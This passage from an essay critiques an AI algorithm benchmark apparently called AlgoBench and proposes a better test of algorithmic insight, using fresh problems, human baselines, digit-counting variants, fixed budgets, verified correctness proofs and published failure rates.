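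The program therefore contains a useful idea and achieves a large gain, but a test of growth rates alone would give it no credit. Comparing outputs also exposed an error in an older program. For the yeast genome, a parallel version of the linear program missed four words it should have reported and wrongly reported three that do occur, so its total was off by only one in 40 million. Reference programs can be wrong, and checking only the total could easily miss the errors.

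### What a test of insight would need

A better test would use unpublished problems and replace each one after use. Skilled people would also attempt the same problems under the same conditions. Without human scores, a low result could mean either that the model lacks insight or that the problems are very hard, a question that AlgoBench left open.

The prompt could ask for the lowest growth rate the model can find and say that inputs may grow without limit, which makes the aim clear without revealing the target. Some problems should have a simple program that is provably optimal, such as finding the largest number in an unsorted list, which takes at least n steps. Otherwise the model could assume that a cleverer method always exists, and the test wouldn't show whether it can recognize when to stop looking.

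Variants of a problem can show whether the model understands why its method works. Suppose the task is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. If each number's digits must also sum to a perfect square, the digit method still works, because the program can track the digit sum so far in each group's state. The growth rate rises from Θ(log n) to O(log² n), and at n = 10¹⁸ the program makes at most about 8.4 million transitions. If the numbers must instead be prime, the method fails, because no remainder modulo a fixed number determines whether the finished number is prime. A solver that understands the method should adapt it to the first variant and abandon it for the second, while one that has only memorized it would probably get at least one wrong.

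The model should be able to run programs and should have a fixed budget, stated in advance. It may write as many drafts and tests as the budget allows but should choose one final answer before the testers run their own tests. It should also explain why the program is correct and why it has the claimed growth rate, and a person or a proof checker should verify the explanation. Timing can't replace this check, as the genome programs show, but a separate score for speed would credit ideas like the division by length.

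Open problems have no reference solution or human score in advance, but testers can still fix the list of problems before the model starts and publish its failures along with its successes. OpenAI's October collection had a success rate of about 9 per cent, which gives readers some idea of how often such a search works. The account of the 3SUM discovery includes no comparable figure.
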